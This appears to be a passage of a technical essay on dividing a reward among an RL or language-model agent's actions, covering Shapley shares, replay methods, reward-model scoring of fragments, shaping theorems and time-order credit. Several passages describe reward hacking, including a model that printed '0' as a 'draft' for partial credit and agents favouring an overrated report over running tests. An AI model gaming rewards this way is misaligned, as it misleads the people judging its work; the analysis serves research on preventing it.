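Li, Lee and Bareinboim trained agents on these shares with a version of PPO, using the agents' own policy as the baseline. They compared this method with ordinary PPO, REINFORCE (the basic policy-gradient method) and eight earlier credit-assignment methods. An agent succeeded if it chose the best action with probability above 0.9 wherever the choice mattered, for 200 episodes in a row.

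The first test checks whether a rule can separate skill from luck. The first of 100 actions leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action earns a point if it is correct. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides the reward, whatever the agent does. A good rule should give the first action more credit for reaching the skill branch, and give the last action on the luck branch no credit. Only the replay method did both, but better credit did not always lead to better learning. With no noise added to the rewards, several other methods matched or beat the replay method across 50 training runs. With noise of standard deviation 3, the replay method did better than all of them, and both PPO and REINFORCE failed.

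In a second, noisier environment, only the first of 100 actions affects the final reward, and every reward has noise with a standard deviation of 10. The replay method succeeded in all 1,000 training runs, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%. Replaying doubled the number of simulated steps per episode, but the method still used about half as many steps in total as PPO.

At each position in the combinatorial lock's chain, the agent can move on for no immediate reward or take a shortcut that ends the run for about half the value of finishing. Every method began with one recorded success, so the test measured learning from a known solution rather than finding one. All the competing methods failed by length 15. The replay method kept learning on longer chains, in a roughly constant number of episodes, but only with a replay buffer that favoured runs containing high-credit actions. PPO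 failed even with a replay buffer.

On the lock, the method needed fewer episodes than the alternatives but not less total simulation, because it used 16 replays per run. Its performance fell on the longest chains because replacing a random set of actions almost always breaks the sequence, so the replay earns no reward.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim expect their method to have little advantage when most actions affect the reward, when the environment is deterministic or when rewards arrive immediately. The method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. A coding sandbox might allow that, but a live website or a conversation with a customer would not. All the experiments used small artificial environments, so they test the principle but not its use with language-model agents.

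A language-model agent's situation includes its whole transcript, so even a useless search changes it, whereas a useless action in the small environments can leave the situation unchanged. Once a replay departs from the record, it therefore never returns to a recorded situation. The algorithm then draws all later actions from the agent's policy, including the ones it was supposed to keep.

When the agent's own policy is the baseline, this shrinks the shares of later actions. Once an earlier action has changed, it makes no difference on average whether a later action counts as kept or replaced, since both come from the same policy. The action at step $t$ can therefore matter only in orders that replace it before any of the $t-1$ actions that preceded it, which is a fraction $1/t$ of all orders. If new draws almost never repeat the recorded text, the average share is the action's advantage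 divided by $t$, so the fiftieth action gets, on average, a fiftieth of its advantage.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim state that weighting each action by its own share gives the same average update as weighting every action by the full return. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it uses the sum of the shares in place of each action's own share. The transcript case is a counterexample, because late actions would get much smaller updates than they should. Their shares would still have the right sign on average, but the agent would learn slowly from those actions.

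### How the baseline changes the answer

In a demonstration with no training, Li, Lee and Bareinboim divided the credit for one perfect run in DoorKey, a 5×5 grid world. In 13 steps, the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. They changed only the baseline, keeping the run and the reward the same.

When the baseline was random behaviour, the credit was nearly even across the steps, since every step had to be right. It tapered off after the door opened, because a random walker near the goal sometimes reaches it by chance. The other baseline was a navigator that takes the shortest path to the goal and ignores walls. The steps after the door then got almost no credit, since the navigator would have taken them too. The credit went in equal parts to picking up the key, opening the door and the steps in the first room that the navigator would have got wrong.

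Both answers satisfy all the Shapley axioms, and neither is more accurate. The first suits someone who wants to know which steps were necessary for success. The second would help a developer who already has a good navigator and wants to know what else to teach it. A share is therefore hard to interpret unless the baseline is stated with it.

### Scores for fragments

Replays always produce complete runs, so a reward model can score them in the usual way. Deletion and filler require scores for fragments, and the usual training gives a reward model no reason to score those sensibly. Most developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt $x$, of which a person preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. The standard Bradley–Terry model converts the two scores into a probability:

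$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\bigr)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded preferences probable. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained this way on complete responses may assign any score to incomplete ones. For example, a model could give every unfinished response zero and still fit the training data perfectly.

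Real models do better than that, but the measurements vary. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cut pairs of responses short and checked whether the model still scored the preferred one higher. It did so 57% of the time after 5 tokens and 60% after 50, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of that weakness is unavoidable, since five tokens reveal little about a response. *TreeBoN* (2024) reports scores that jump from sentence to sentence, where one sentence added 3.70 points and another removed 2.66.

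Other results are more encouraging. *InCo-DPO* (2025) finds a correlation of 0.81 between scores for the first 100 tokens and for the full response, although this includes some responses shorter than 100 tokens, which counted as perfect matches. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), which used 50 prompts, the correlation rises from 0.51 after the first block of text to 0.97 after the third.

All of these fragments are beginnings, and the model might at least be given a beginning when a response stops early. Most coalitions leave out an action but keep a later one. Of the 1,048,576 coalitions of twenty actions, only 21 are beginnings, counting the empty and the full run. A report that describes an edit missing from the run is probably further from the training data than half a report. Shares also depend on differences between scores, so a model can rank responses fairly well and still produce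 poor shares.

Rashid and colleagues propose training directly on the beginnings of responses, giving each the label of its full response. They acknowledge that people would find such fragments hard to compare. With enough data, the scores reflect how likely one beginning is to lead to a better final response than another. This forecast differs from the approval the unfinished text would deserve if the agent had stopped there. The method also doesn't cover coalitions that skip an earlier action but include a later one.

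Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit rule-based scoring that checks only the final answer. Suppose a mathematics solution has nine steps followed by a line with the correct answer. If deleting some lines leaves the others unchanged, a coalition scores 1 if it includes the answer line and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value then gives all the credit to the answer line and none to the reasoning, which brings back the crude rule of rewarding only the last action.

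Partial credit gives the agent something new to exploit. *Agnostics* (2025) describes an experiment in which a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write programs in Lua. A program earned 1 point if it passed all the tests and 0.2 if it ran without error but gave a wrong output. During training, the average partial reward rose faster than the full reward. The model often announced a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem, for instance by printing "0". It solved far fewer held-out problems than a comparable model trained without partial credit. The partial points were part of the direct reward, not a coalition value, but giving points to incomplete runs when calculating an action's share would create a similar incentive.

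### An arbitrary zero

Comparisons also leave the zero point of a reward model undefined. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant $c$ to both doesn't change the predicted preference. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, sets the zero point by shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations average zero. This choice is a convention, and a single shift for all prompts cannot determine a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt.

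In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) show that such constants matter when developers compare scores across prompts. For each of six reward models, they subtracted each prompt's average score from its responses' scores and then kept the top 30% of responses. These responses were less helpful than those kept using the original scores, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The constants in these models evidently carried some information about quality, even though training on comparisons does not ensure this.

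Now suppose a rule sets $v(\varnothing) = 0$ by convention, as Cao and colleagues do, and uses the reward model for every other coalition. Adding $c$ to the model's scores gives

$$v'(\varnothing) = 0, \qquad v'(S) = v(S) + c \quad \text{for every other } S$$

When an action joins a coalition that already has members, the constant cancels. When it joins first, its marginal contribution changes by $c$. Each of the $N$ actions comes first in a fraction $1/N$ of the orders, so

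$$\phi_i(v') = \phi_i(v) + \frac{c}{N}$$

In the coding example, adding a constant of −6 lowers every share by 2. The share for reading the log falls from 1.67 to −0.33, the edit's from 5.67 to 3.67 and the report's from 2.67 to 0.67. Training would then discourage the agent from reading logs, even though the reward model ranks every pair of runs exactly as before. The problem is just as large in longer runs, because the shift per action and the average share shrink in the same proportion.

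The shift can bias training because the agent's choices affect how long a run is. If all runs had the same number of actions, the shift would only add noise, because adding the same number to every weight leaves the average update unchanged. With a negative constant, each action loses $|c|/N$, which is smaller in a longer run. If the shares serve directly as weights, training then favours choices that lead to longer runs, so an agent could learn to pad its work because of a number that no human judgement determined. A positive constant favours shorter runs.

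The solution is to score both sides of every comparison with the same model. Scoring the empty run with the reward model makes the constant cancel, though an empty response is an unusual thing to score. The constant also cancels in the replay method, which compares complete runs on the same task, and in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average from every score. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out the GRPO case for prompt-specific offsets.

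### Errors that a correct total hides

The reward model's other errors on fragments remain after the constant is removed. Let $e(S)$ be the error in the score for coalition $S$. Shapley values are linear, so the shares of $v + e$ are the correct shares plus the Shapley values of $e$. If the scores for the full and the empty run are right, these extra amounts add up to zero, so the errors move credit from some actions to others without changing the total.

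Suppose a reward model gives a run with a report but no edit 5 points instead of the correct 2, whether or not the agent read the log. Its other scores are correct, including the 10 for the full run. The report's share rises from 2.67 to 4.17 and the edit's falls from 5.67 to 4.17, so the agent gets as much credit for writing about the repair as for making it.

Uniform weighting would not have this problem, because it uses only the score for the full run. With Shapley shares, an agent can gain from any style of report that the model overrates when the work itself is missing, even if the style adds nothing to the score of the finished run. The agent can hack the split this way while the total stays accurate, so a developer who compared the model's scores with people's ratings of complete runs would find no error.

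## Efficiency: shares that add up to the whole approval

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the 10 points the reviewer gave the complete run, which is the only score the reviewer actually gave. The total reward used in training therefore matches the reviewer's score, however inaccurate the guessed scores are for runs that never took place.

### Why the best policies stay the same

Write $R(\tau)$ for the approval of a run $\tau$ and $\phi_t(\tau)$ for the share of its $t$-th action. A policy $\pi$ produces each run with some probability $P_\pi(\tau)$, which depends on the agent and its environment but not on how anyone divides the score. If the shares of every run add up to its approval, then

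$$J_\phi(\pi) = \sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau) \sum_t \phi_t(\tau) = \sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\, R(\tau) = J(\pi)$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the approval the policy can expect, and $J_\phi(\pi)$ is the total it can expect when it collects the shares instead. The two are equal for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove this in *RUDDER*, which introduced a method for moving a late reward to the earlier steps that caused it. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) restates the result for agents that observe only part of their situation. The result still holds with a KL penalty, because the penalty changes $J(\pi)$ and $J_\phi(\pi)$ by the same amount.

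Strictly, efficiency makes the shares add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Subtracting $v(\varnothing)$, the value of the empty run, lowers every policy's total by the same amount, as long as that value is the same for all runs of a task. So an automatic "Done." message that always earns 1 point is harmless.

The proof uses only the efficiency axiom, so any split that adds up to the whole approval has the same guarantee. If the approval is 10, we could divide it equally, give it all to the last action, or give −1,000 to the first action and 1,010 to the last. The guarantee is therefore no reason to prefer the Shapley value to these splits. Arjona-Medina and colleagues write that, in their own method too, any split that preserves the totals keeps the best policies, while a good split makes learning faster. They also concede that it is difficult to prove that training will reach a best policy.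 The theorem covers all 52 Atari games they tested, but their method learned faster than a PPO baseline in 32 and more slowly in 20.

Efficiency is also easy to restore. *RUDDER* calculates each step's contribution from a network's forecasts of the final reward. The forecasts are imperfect, so the contributions rarely add up to the real reward, and the method adds the difference as an extra reward at the end. The same correction works for any rule. In the coding example, removing one action at a time gives shares of 4, 8 and 4, and adding −6 at the end brings the total back to 10.

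### A hack keeps its appeal

The theorem preserves the ranking of policies by approval, including any policy that ranks high because it deceives the reviewer. Suppose approval is the sum of a run's true worth $u$ and the reviewer's error $e$, and the reviewer adds 2 points whenever there is a report:

| Actions present | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
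| True worth | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Reviewer's error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Approval | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

By linearity, an action's share of the approval is its share of the true worth plus its share of the error. Reading the log (A) and editing the code (B) never change the error, so they are null players in the error game and get zero from it. The report (C) gets all 2 points of the error, which raises its share from 0.67 points for the true worth to 2.67 for the approval. Reading the log gets 1.67 points and editing the code gets 5.67, whether the true worth or the approval is being divided.

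Suppose that after the edit the agent can either write the report or run the full test suite, and that the tests add 3 points to any coalition they join and the reviewer judges them correctly. The run with the tests is worth 9 points and receives 9 points of approval, while the run with the report is worth 8 but receives 10. An agent that maximises approval therefore writes the report. Under every efficient rule, the shares add up to 10 for the run with the report and 9 for the run with the tests, so no efficient rule changes which run has the higher total.

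Under an efficient rule, the shares of the error always add up to the error in the total, so the choice of rule affects only how the error is divided among the actions. An equal split would spread the 2 points over all three actions. If the reviewer added the 2 points only when a report described an actual edit, the Shapley value would assign 1 point to the report and 1 to the edit, even though the edit was sound and the mistake was about the report.

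A developer who knows about the error can do better by breaking the axiom. If they cut the report's share to 0.67 and leave the other 2 points unassigned, the run's shares total 8, which is its true worth, and the tests become the better choice. The Shapley value can help to find such an error because here it puts the whole excess on one action. A person checking the shares might ask why a short report gets almost half as much as the repair, but they would need some independent idea of what the report was worth.

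### Potential-based shaping and the SCAR theorem

*SCAR*, by Cao and colleagues, uses Shapley values as rewards and includes a theorem that the best policies stay the same. The paper attributes this to an older, stronger result about extra rewards.

Developers have long added bonuses to guide an agent towards a distant goal, and agents have long exploited them. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, describes a typical failure, in which a bonus for entering some area makes it profitable to leave and come back many times. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to bonuses that lack a particular form. The safe form is

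$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ is the situation before the action, $s'$ the situation after it and $\gamma$ the discount factor, which is 1 when there is no discounting. The *potential* $\Phi$ assigns a number to each situation, such as an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal. Leaving a good situation costs what entering it paid, so going round in circles earns nothing. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), this is the only kind of added reward that keeps the best policies the same whatever the environment's dynamics. Later work extended it to potentials that also depend on the action or the time step.

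Without discounting, the bonuses over a run add up to $\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$, because the potentials in between cancel. The starting potential is fixed, but the agent's actions can affect where the run ends and therefore the final potential. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With the final potential added to the reward, the worse ending scores 1,000 and the better one 110. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run ends fixes this problem.

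With that condition, the bonuses still to come from any situation $s$ add up to $-\Phi(s)$ whatever the agent does next, so they can't favour one next action over another. This guarantee is stronger than equal totals over complete runs, and it matters because of how most algorithms use rewards. PPO, for example, weights an action by the rewards that follow it, compared with a forecast, and treats earlier rewards as fixed. That is sound as long as an action can't change the reward for an earlier one.

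Shapley shares break this condition because they depend on later actions. If the coding agent stops after the edit, the approval is 6 and the shares are 1 for the log and 5 for the edit. If it goes on to write the report, those two shares become 1.67 and 5.67. A potential that produced these shares would have to equal their running total after the edit, up to a constant. The agent's situation after the edit is the same in both cases, but the total is 6 in one and 7.33 in the other, so no function of the situation can match both.

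In their appendix, Cao and colleagues set out to prove that the new rewards differ from the old by a difference of potentials, but they never give a potential. Instead, they add up the rewards over a run, use efficiency to show that the total has not changed, and conclude that the best policies are the same. The conclusion is correct for policies compared by their expected totals, but the proof establishes the equal-totals result from *RUDDER*, which an equal split also satisfies.

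The choice between the report and the tests shows what the weaker guarantee leaves open:

| Run | A (log) | B (edit) | Last action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with the report | 1.67 | 5.67 | 2.67 | 10 |
| Ends with the tests | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 |

An algorithm that counts only the rewards from the choice onwards compares 2.67 for the report with 3 for the tests, so it trains the agent to run the tests, although the run with the report gets more approval. The report raises the approval by 4 points, but 1.33 of these go to the log and the edit, which come before the choice and so aren't counted. In two of their three tasks, Cao and colleagues gave 80% of the approval as Shapley shares and the rest at the end of the response. With that mixture, the comparison is 4.13 for the report against 4.2 for the tests, so the agent is still trained to run the tests. The comparison agrees with the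 totals only when the Shapley part is below 75%.

The bias happens to help here because the reviewer overrated the report. If the same scores had come from an accurate reviewer, the bias would have made the agent lose a point.

Weighting every action by the sum of all shares in the run would remove the bias. But that sum equals the approval, so every action would get the same weight and the split would have no effect. A split can improve learning only if the algorithm assigns some shares to particular steps, and then it matters whether those shares depend on what comes later.

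Arjona-Medina and colleagues recognized this problem, and they call a split causal if each payment depends only on the run so far. They point out that a related technique can't be used directly to choose the current action, because its bonuses depend on the next one. Of three ways to measure contributions, they prefer the change in the forecast from one step to the next, partly because the other two use later information and tend to give noisy payments. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), which converts exploration bonuses into a safe form, limits its guarantee to bonuses that do not depend on the agent's future actions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) states the same condition and explains intuitively that the conversion takes back all the agent's accumulated bonuses at the last step.

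### Attention-based credit

An earlier method of dividing a reward model's score also satisfied efficiency and took almost no extra computation. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used the reward model's attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each token when it computes the score. The method averaged the weights in the last layer, rescaled them to add up to 1 over the response, and gave each token the matching fraction of the score.

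Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the total. Mistakes in a response that scores well overall therefore get positive credit, and good parts of one that scores badly get negative credit. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and Cao and colleagues illustrate it with a review that praises a film but calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through". That phrase's Shapley shares were negative, but attention-based credit gave it almost nothing and gave much of the score to the final full stop.

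The rule also depends heavily on where the reward model's zero is set, which is arbitrary. Subtracting a constant from every score can turn a positive total negative and reverse the sign of every share.

Chan and colleagues also appeal to potential-based shaping. Their potential is the attention accumulated so far multiplied by the score of the finished response. That score depends on text the model has not yet written. If the model always continues a given text in the same way, the text so far determines the score, but the potential then changes as training changes the model. At the end of the response the potential equals the full score instead of zero, so in the simplest version of the method the model receives the score twice. Doubling every score does not change which policy scores best, but it halves the relative weight of the KL penalty. The version they recommend distributes part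 of the score according to attention and gives the rest at the end. This keeps the total unchanged, so the equal-totals proof applies.

In experiments by Chan and colleagues, attention-based credit earned a higher average reward during training than giving the whole reward to the last token or splitting it equally among tokens. The margin was large when a small model learned to write positive film reviews (8.32 against 7.21 and 6.60) and small for summaries (9.18 against 9.03 for both). In dialogue, a language model judge preferred responses from the model trained with attention-based credit to those from the model trained on final rewards 69% of the time. Chan and colleagues warn that optimising the reward model's score more effectively could also worsen reward hacking. They saw no sign of this, but did not explore it fully.

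The equal split is a useful comparison because it adds no information about which tokens mattered. When Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be longer, up to 140–160 tokens, training on final rewards became unstable and often lost a good policy it had already found. Training on equal shares stayed stable, so spreading the reward out evidently helped PPO by itself.

How much the equal split helps is unclear. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, it did better than final rewards on a dialogue task (6.44 to 5.78) but worse on film reviews. Cao and colleagues reused the same code for both tasks and found the reverse, with the equal split ahead on film reviews (7.73 to 6.86) and behind on dialogue (6.17 to 6.93). The figures are not strictly comparable, since one team averaged rewards during training and the other measured them on test prompts afterwards. Still, the theorem does not predict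 which of the two rules will do better.

### Discounting, clipping and rescaling

The equal-totals proof adds up shares from different steps at face value. Many reinforcement-learning systems discount later rewards, so moving credit along the run changes its value. At a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward at step 1 weighs about 2.7 times as much as the same reward at step 100. For a 100-step run with an approval of 10, the agent's discounted total depends on the split:

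| Who gets the 10 points | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| The first action | 10 |
| All actions equally | 6.34 |
| The last action | 3.70 |

With discounting, an agent could gain by doing its highly rewarded work early, even if the finished run was slightly worse. Potential-based shaping still works with discounting because its formula includes the discount factor. For other splits, a simple solution is not to discount, and both Chan and colleagues and Cao and colleagues set the factor to 1.

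Clipping, which replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit, also changes the totals. If a developer caps shares at 5 to keep training stable, the coding agent's edit loses 0.67 points and the run's total falls to 9.33. An agent that made the same repair in two smaller edits, each with a share below 5, would keep the full 10. Clipping therefore favours runs that spread their credit over many actions, and an agent could learn to split up its work just to avoid the cap.

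An extreme form keeps only the sign of each reward, as is common for Atari games. The example run would then get 3 points for its three positive shares, and a run with ten trivial improvements would get 10. Arjona-Medina and colleagues avoided this in their Atari experiments by dividing rewards by the largest value seen so far, which preserves their proportions.

Dividing all shares by the same positive number is safe because it scales every policy's total equally, but dividing each run's shares by a number taken from that run can change which run scores higher. If a developer divides by each run's largest share, the example run's total falls from 10 to 10/5.67, or 1.76. A poor run with an approval of 3, split into three equal shares of 1, keeps its total of 3 and now scores higher than the example run.

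Adding a constant to every share is equally risky when runs differ in length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to each step's reward turns the penalty into a gain, so the best policy is never to reach the goal.

### Do people judge by the sum?

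An efficient rule can divide any score a person gives, whether or not the person reached it by adding up the merits of individual steps. Many methods assume that people do judge this way. These methods show people pairs of short clips, called segments, and fit a reward for each step with the Bradley–Terry model, using the sum of a segment's step rewards as its score. This approach is attractive for credit assignment because it produces step rewards directly, without coalition values, and the rewards add up to the predicted score by construction. *SP3O* (2026) reports that most work in the field still relies on it.

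Knox and colleagues think people judge the quality of decisions instead. In their model, the appeal of a segment $\sigma$ depends on its *regret*, which measures how far each action fell short of the best one available:

$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \bigl[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\bigr]$$

$V^*(s_t)$ is the expected total reward under the best policy from the situation $s_t$, and $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected total if the action $a_t$ is taken there first. The two are equal for a best action, which therefore has zero regret. In one illustration, a clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In another clip, a car escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, since nothing bad has happened yet. The second has lower regret, and most people would presumably prefer it. The models also treat luck differently, because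 a winning lottery ticket has a high reward even if buying it was a poor decision.

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers the rules and payoffs of a delivery game played on a grid, then asked which of two segments they preferred. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted held-out choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for the sum model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% assigned to a person's actual choice. Both models leave most of the variation unexplained.

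More direct support for the regret model comes from pairs with the same difference in summed reward, where people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the vehicle's position more. When Knox and colleagues used the preferences to learn rewards, the regret model needed less data to produce near-optimal behaviour. With large training sets both models succeeded, but the sum model needed a second batch of comparisons that the team had collected to help it, and without that batch it produced behaviour worse than random.

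The main evidence for the sum model is that people can learn to follow it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used similar delivery games. They showed each segment's sum to 39 people, its regret to 43 and neither to 42. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers, but their choices moved towards whichever model the display matched. Teaching people to calculate one of the quantities had the same effect, with ten people in each group. When participants then played an unfamiliar game, only the training in sums carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret was too tiring to work out. However, the preferences of people trained to use sums led to comparatively poor learned rewards.

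So how people judge depends partly on what a developer shows them and what they are asked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier results from Knox and colleagues as a reason to reject the sum model when simulating human judgements. It compares complete runs instead of segments, and acknowledges that this makes credit assignment harder.

For complete runs, much of the disagreement disappears. Knox and colleagues show that if two runs start from the same situation, both reach an end and involve no chance, then ranking them by regret is the same as ranking them by total reward. Both models are sums over actions, but one adds up reward and the other adds up the quality of each decision. A developer who fits the total-reward model to people who judge by regret will therefore mistake decision quality for reward, a confusion that *Learning Optimal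 Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines.

However, comparisons of complete runs cannot determine how to divide the approval, because any two sets of step rewards with the same totals fit them equally well. A language-model agent's situation includes everything it has done so far, so step rewards can reproduce any approval score. In the coding example, the three actions could receive rewards of 0, 6 and 4 in order, or many other combinations with the same total.

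Scores for incomplete runs could narrow the choice, but the result would depend on how people judge those runs. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people evaluate an unfinished run by imagining how it will probably continue. They may prefer a segment that has earned nothing if they expect it to end well, and reverse that preference if they expect it to end badly. Suppose the reviewer in the example sees only the log and the edit, assumes that a report will follow, and gives 9 points instead of 6. The report's Shapley share falls from 2.67 to 1.67, and the log and the edit each gain half a point.

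## Symmetry: whether the order of actions should matter

Under symmetry, it does not matter which action came first, so the Shapley value averages over every order in which the actions could be added. In the coding example, three of the six orders add the report before the edit it describes, and one can reasonably ask why the calculation should include them.

Averaging over orders protects actions that come early. When two actions are both essential, using the real order gives all the credit to the later one, while averaging over both orders gives each half. Reading the log similarly receives 1.67 points instead of 0. The real order can also be accidental. An agent that needs both the documentation and the test results may read them in either order, and a rule based on the real order credits only the one it read last.

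The objection is that some orders describe runs no agent could produce. A web agent, for example, can't open the third search result without searching first. Putting the report before the edit is less of a problem, because it only requires a score for a report without an edit, and an agent could skip the edit and still write the report. The rule requires scores for both kinds of case, and wrong scores shift credit between actions. When the reward model overrated reports with no edit behind them, 1.5 points moved from the edit to the report.

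### Leaving out the impossible orders

One compromise is to average only over the orders that could have happened. Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern proposed this in 1992, and Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, call the result the precedence Shapley value. A developer first states which actions must come before which. The rule then gives equal weight to every order that respects these constraints and drops the rest:

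| Constraint | Orders left | Coalition values used | A (log) | B (edit) | C (report) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley value) | 6 | 8 | 1.67 | 5.67 | 2.67 |
| Edit before report | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4.67 | 3.33 |
| Log and edit before report | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Log, then edit, then report | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

If the edit always precedes the report, nobody has to score a report without an edit, and the 1.5-point error disappears. But the report's share also rises, and each further constraint reduces the log's share.

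Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek (2022), in *Values of Games for Information Decomposition*, note that ordinary symmetry is no longer enough to determine a single rule under such constraints. Faigle and Kern replaced it with a stronger condition. When a group of actions earns something only if it is complete, each action's share is proportional to the number of allowed orders in which it comes last in the group. Without constraints, every action in the group comes last equally often, so the shares are equal.

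This condition can deny credit to enabling steps. If the edit can only follow the log and 6 points require both, the edit always comes last and gets all 6. Lee and colleagues make this an explicit axiom, "maximal support". Algaba, van den Brink and Dietz (2017), in *Power Measures and Solutions for Games Under Precedence Constraints*, object to the null player axiom in this setting because it gives zero to an action that adds nothing in any allowed order, even if other actions could not have happened without it. They would require a zero only if the actions that depend on it also contribute nothing.

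Their alternative divides each group's Harsanyi dividend in proportion to each member's standing in the hierarchy, using a measure the developer chooses. Suppose all actions have equal standing and the order is log, edit, report. The log and the edit together account for 6 points, and the full run adds 4, so the log and the edit get 4.33 each and the report gets 1.33. The log's share rises from zero to match the edit's, even though the coalition values and constraints are unchanged, so a developer would need a good reason for the choice of measure.

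Algaba and colleagues also point out that useless actions can affect the precedence Shapley value of others. Suppose a run earns 1 point if it contains both a test and a report, in either order, so each gets ½. The agent then proofreads the report, which must come after writing it, and changes nothing. Three orders of the three actions are now possible, and the test completes the pair in two of them, so its share rises to ⅔ and the report's falls to ⅓. The proofreading itself gets nothing, as the null player axiom requires.

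### When only one order counts

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) drop symmetry altogether in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. Like Il Idrissi and colleagues, they average marginal contributions over the orders in which players can join, weighting the orders by any probability distribution the developer chooses.

They developed the method to explain predictions, and *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, now offers it. They argue against symmetry for inputs that carry the same information. If one input fully determines another, symmetry splits the credit equally between them, but someone looking for causes may want to give it all to the first.

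These rules are the only ones that satisfy efficiency, linearity, the null player axiom and a fourth condition, that no share may be negative if adding an action never lowers the score. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) gives this theorem and credits it to Weber. Frye and colleagues leave out the fourth condition, which makes their version slightly too strong. Without that condition, a developer could give the order A, B, C a weight of 2 and the order C, B, A a weight of −1. The shares in the coding example would then be −4, 8 and 6, which still add up to 10, but the log would lose 4 points even though it did no harm.

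If all the weight goes to a single order, there is nothing left to average. With the actions numbered in that order, the rule reduces to one list of marginal contributions:

$$\phi_t = v(\{1,\dots,t\}) - v(\{1,\dots,t-1\})$$

The values in between cancel, so the list adds up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

Such a list measures what each step adds to the steps before it. Frye and colleagues trained a network to detect epileptic seizures in one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. The time-order shares fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, while the Shapley values stayed within a factor of ten throughout. Each recording starts at an arbitrary moment, so the early steps get the credit only because they come first and the later steps repeat their information.

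Early steps can also get credit for what they lead to. In a model that predicts income from census data, a person's sex had a fairly small Shapley value, but it had the largest share of any feature once Frye and colleagues required sex, age, race and native country to come before the other eight features. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and their method fills in missing features with values that are typical given the ones already present. Filling in the rest of an agent's run in a similar way solves the problem with the log, because reading the log makes a good edit more likely.

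### Time-order credit

Let the agent's own policy fill in everything after step $t$. The value of the first $t$ actions is then the expected approval from that point on, so $v(\{1,\dots,t\}) = V(s_{t+1})$, and the list of marginal contributions becomes *time-order credit*:

$$c_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

After the last action, nothing is left to expect, and $V(s_{T+1})$ is simply the approval $R$. Adding up the credits therefore gives

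$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t = R - V(s_1)$$

which is the approval minus the expected approval at the start.

Suppose approval is 1 if the programmer accepts a repair and 0 otherwise, and the agent starts with a 20% chance of acceptance. Reading the log raises the chance to 50%, opening another file leaves it unchanged, and making the right edit raises it to 100%. Each action's credit is the change in expected approval, so the credits are 0.3, 0 and 0.5. They add up to 0.8, the difference between the final approval of 1 and the 0.2 expected at the start.

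Time-order credits also suit policy gradients. An action's credit, averaged over everything that could follow the action, equals its advantage, so weighting actions by accurate credits gives the same average update as weighting every action by the whole approval. Each credit depends only on the run so far, which avoids the bias that Shapley shares caused in the choice between writing a report and running the tests. The run with the report received 10 points and the run with the tests received 9. If the agent chooses each half the time, the expected approval before the choice is 9.5, so the report gets +0.5 and the tests get −0.5. Training with these credits follows the approval, including the 2 points that the reviewer added by mistake.

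### OPPO and TRACE

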